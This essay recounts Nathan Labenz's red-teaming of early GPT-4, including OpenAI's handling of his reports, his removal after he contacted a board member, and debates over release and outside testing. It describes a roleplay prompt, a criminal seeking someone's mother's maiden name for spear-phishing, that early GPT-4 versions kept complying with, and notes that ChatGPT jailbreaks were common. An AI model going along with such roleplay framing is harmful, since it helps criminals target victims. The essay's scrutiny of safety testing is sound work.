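Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's work on deploying GPT-4 from shortly before training ended until the first approvals for early use, partly corroborates this. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described the Safety edition to him, and Adler replied that the refusals in the initial GPT-4 were "very brittle". Adler didn't say he had seen Labenz's tests, but he was in a good position to know how well the early safeguards worked.

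OpenAI told Labenz that he had seen only a moment in a longer process, and he came to believe this was at least partly true. The company spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It also launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, and Labenz tried his saved red-team prompts on it the first day. People soon found many jailbreaks, though these took some creativity. Still, he judged ChatGPT "hugely better" than the Safety edition and emailed OpenAI to say so.

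ChatGPT showed that OpenAI had better techniques than Labenz had seen, but because it used a different model, it didn't show that they would work equally well on GPT-4. Labenz inferred that OpenAI had chosen GPT-3.5 partly to learn from misuse while the stakes were lower. Adler says, more simply, that OpenAI didn't consider GPT-4 ready, partly because its safety mitigations weren't finished. Both explanations could be true, and neither fits Labenz's earlier fear that the company wasn't serious about safety.

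One of Labenz's old prompts for spear-phishing, or phishing aimed at a particular person, kept working. It told the model to play a criminal trying to learn someone's mother's maiden name, and he had made the criminality so obvious that any reasonable safeguard should have caught it. He submitted the example to OpenAI in the required format during the red teaming.

Labenz repeated the test whenever OpenAI updated the model and emailed the company the result, and staff thanked him for the feedback. By his account, GPT-4-early, GPT-4-launch and the June 2023 update all complied. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI previewed in November 2023, refused the blatant version but still complied with a subtler one.

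A single prompt is weak evidence of how often GPT-4-launch failed overall. It is better evidence of how OpenAI handled reports, because the company had known about this failure for roughly a year. OpenAI may have decided that fixing it wasn't a priority. Labenz notes that by late 2023 people could get the same help from many uncensored versions of Llama 2. Or the report may have been lost among others. In the 2025 interview, Adler complains that when a safeguard fails, outsiders can't tell whether the company expected and accepted the failure or didn't foresee it. He wants companies to say in advance how robust they think their safeguards are.

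Labenz kept the spear-phishing result quiet for most of 2023 because he didn't want to encourage crime or damage Waymark's relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. Outside testers who are also customers may have a commercial reason not to publish what they find.

The episode doesn't show whether control was falling behind capability. Labenz's two months of access were too short to establish a trend, and nobody has a common scale for comparing the two. An easier question is whether a developer can predict what its next model will be able to do, which matters because the developer has to prepare safeguards for those abilities.

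OpenAI reports some success at this. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next word, using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most groups of problems in a coding test. But it acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Labenz made a similar point in November 2023, saying that people can't tell from a forecast of the loss which tasks a new model will suddenly be able to do.

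### What the people responsible knew

Labenz says the red team was "not that good of an effort". It was small and most members did little. They had relevant expertise, but many didn't seem to know how to get good results from a language model, which took some skill in 2022. One reported that the model was no better than GPT-3. For a while, Labenz wrote about half the posts in the red team's channel. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance. It also told them not to run benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models), so Labenz typed in some of the questions by hand.

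OpenAI's system card describes a larger effort, with more than 50 experts and repeated rounds of testing. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Labenz saw one channel for two months and OpenAI kept testing after he left. He later learned that teams at Microsoft had also been studying the model. But the number of experts doesn't show how much work they did. At 10 to 40 hours each, the range Murgia reported, 50 people would have contributed 500 to 2,000 hours in total, while Labenz alone spent hundreds of hours.

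Labenz also thought that OpenAI's staff underestimated what they had built. Adler's explanation is that people at the company first used the base model, which was so hard to direct that some wondered whether making models larger had stopped working. The version trained to follow instructions impressed Adler far more. He says he was "vaguely frightened" by where the trend might lead, though not by the specific risk of GPT-4, which is close to Labenz's view.

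Labenz asked whether OpenAI planned to release the model as it was, and staff assured him that it didn't. When he asked how well controlled the model had to be before launch, they wouldn't tell him. He said he didn't need to know the model's size or training techniques, only whether OpenAI had a reasonable plan. They said there was a plan but wouldn't describe it.

OpenAI's silence doesn't show that its plan was poor, but it left Labenz unable to judge. In the technical report, OpenAI says it withheld details such as GPT-4's size and training method because of competition and safety. Those reasons apply less well to release criteria, because a rival would learn little about how to build GPT-4 from knowing how often it had to refuse dangerous requests before OpenAI would release it.

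Labenz then told the staff that he felt he had to raise his concerns with someone beyond them. He says they neither approved nor forbade it. He described what he had found to a few friends with good connections in AI. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board, and he soon spoke to one of its members. The board member had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but hadn't tried it and felt confident they could get access if they wanted it. Labenz urged them to use the model and to investigate the gap between its capabilities and OpenAI's controls.

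Not long afterwards, the staff running the red team called him to an online meeting. They said they had heard he was talking to people, that this was inappropriate, and that they were ending his participation. Labenz later worked out that another red teamer had reported him. He believes that person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then told him that the team had accused him of "indiscretions" and that they would deal with the matter internally from then on.

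In his March 2023 account, Labenz said the programme "wound down". He mentioned reports to some of OpenAI's leaders, but not the board member or his own removal from the programme.

OpenAI's side of the dispute comes only from Labenz, and no public statement from the company about his removal has turned up. Even in his telling, OpenAI had some grounds to object, because he had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. He says he spoke only to a few trusted people and never went to the press. By his account, though, OpenAI hadn't offered testers an official way to reach the board, so a tester who distrusted the staff's assurances could either drop the matter or look for his own way to reach it. Labenz later warned OpenAI that keeping testers uninformed made leaks more likely. He says staff acknowledged that they had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently.

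The board member's unfamiliarity with GPT-4 is limited evidence because it concerns one director, several months before release, and Labenz admits that repeated recall may have distorted his memory of the conversation. But OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the company's mission, and a director who had seen only a demonstration would have struggled to question what management said about the model.

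Labenz made all this public in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Labenz suggested that the poorly informed director might be an example of this alleged lack of candor, though he doubted that his own complaint had caused the dismissal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, cautioned that basically every party denied that the conflict was about a specific disagreement over safety. Labenz's account therefore does little to explain why the board acted, even if it is accurate about what one director knew a year earlier.

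### Whether OpenAI should have released GPT-4

In late 2022, Wiblin doubted that releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 was good for the world. He thought it would attract more investment in powerful AI and set a precedent for releasing capable models quickly. By the time of the interview, he and Labenz had both become more sympathetic to OpenAI's decision.

Labenz's main argument was about what he calls a compute overhang. Building a model takes data, computing power and an algorithm. Data and computing power were growing anyway, partly because of online video and gaming, and he thinks good algorithms are fairly easy to find. He guesses that the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, can be written in fewer than 50 lines of code. If he is right, a company that hides its progress doesn't prevent others from catching up, and the public gets a bigger shock when they do. Releasing weaker models first gives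 people a chance to find problems before the stakes rise.

Wiblin added that AI research had been growing exponentially before GPT-4, so specialists already knew that something important was happening, but lawmakers and social scientists mostly didn't. Another year of secrecy would have left them with less time to prepare. Labenz also stressed the direct benefits, especially for people who can't afford a doctor or lawyer.

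The argument about preparation supports telling people what AI can do, but OpenAI could have done some of that without selling GPT-4, for example by briefing governments or publishing demonstrations. Labenz would presumably answer that these are poor substitutes for using the model. He says few experts outside machine learning wanted to reorganise their research around GPT-3, and that it took a model as good as GPT-4 to interest them.

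Adler describes a deeper disagreement inside OpenAI. Some staff cared mainly about whether people could use GPT-4 to do harm, while others worried that releasing it would start a race. Longer testing wouldn't have resolved the second concern. OpenAI commissioned a panel of skilled forecasters to predict how the public would react to louder and quieter launches. Adler thinks the release gave companies commercial reasons to start racing, and he considers the resulting conditions dangerous.

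Whether Labenz or Adler has the better case depends largely on how soon someone else would have released a comparable model. One fact Labenz cited counts against him. In November 2023, 15 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, he noted that it still led every other public model by seven or eight points on a broad test of academic knowledge. If good algorithms were so easy to find, rivals should have come closer by then, unless they had strong models they hadn't released.

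Labenz ended up supporting wide use of existing models and a pause in building much larger ones. He called himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser".

### How outside testing has changed

Outside testers still sometimes examine models without all of their safeguards. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with some external filters disabled. Those models were already public, so the results couldn't affect whether OpenAI released them.

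Testers can also learn more about release criteria than Labenz could. OpenAI now has a Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds and describes the safeguards required when a model reaches them. The company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders can compare its decision with a stated standard.

Developers have also promised outsiders access before release. In July 2023, OpenAI and others made a White House commitment to independent testing, which reassured Labenz at the time. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

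But such promises can weaken. In 2025, Labenz introduced his interview with Adler as partly about how OpenAI's commitments to safety testing had eroded.

Labenz already had access to the model, but he also needed an official way to take his concerns past the staff running the programme, and some protection from losing his access if he used it. A board committee could provide such a route, but only if outside testers could report to it directly.
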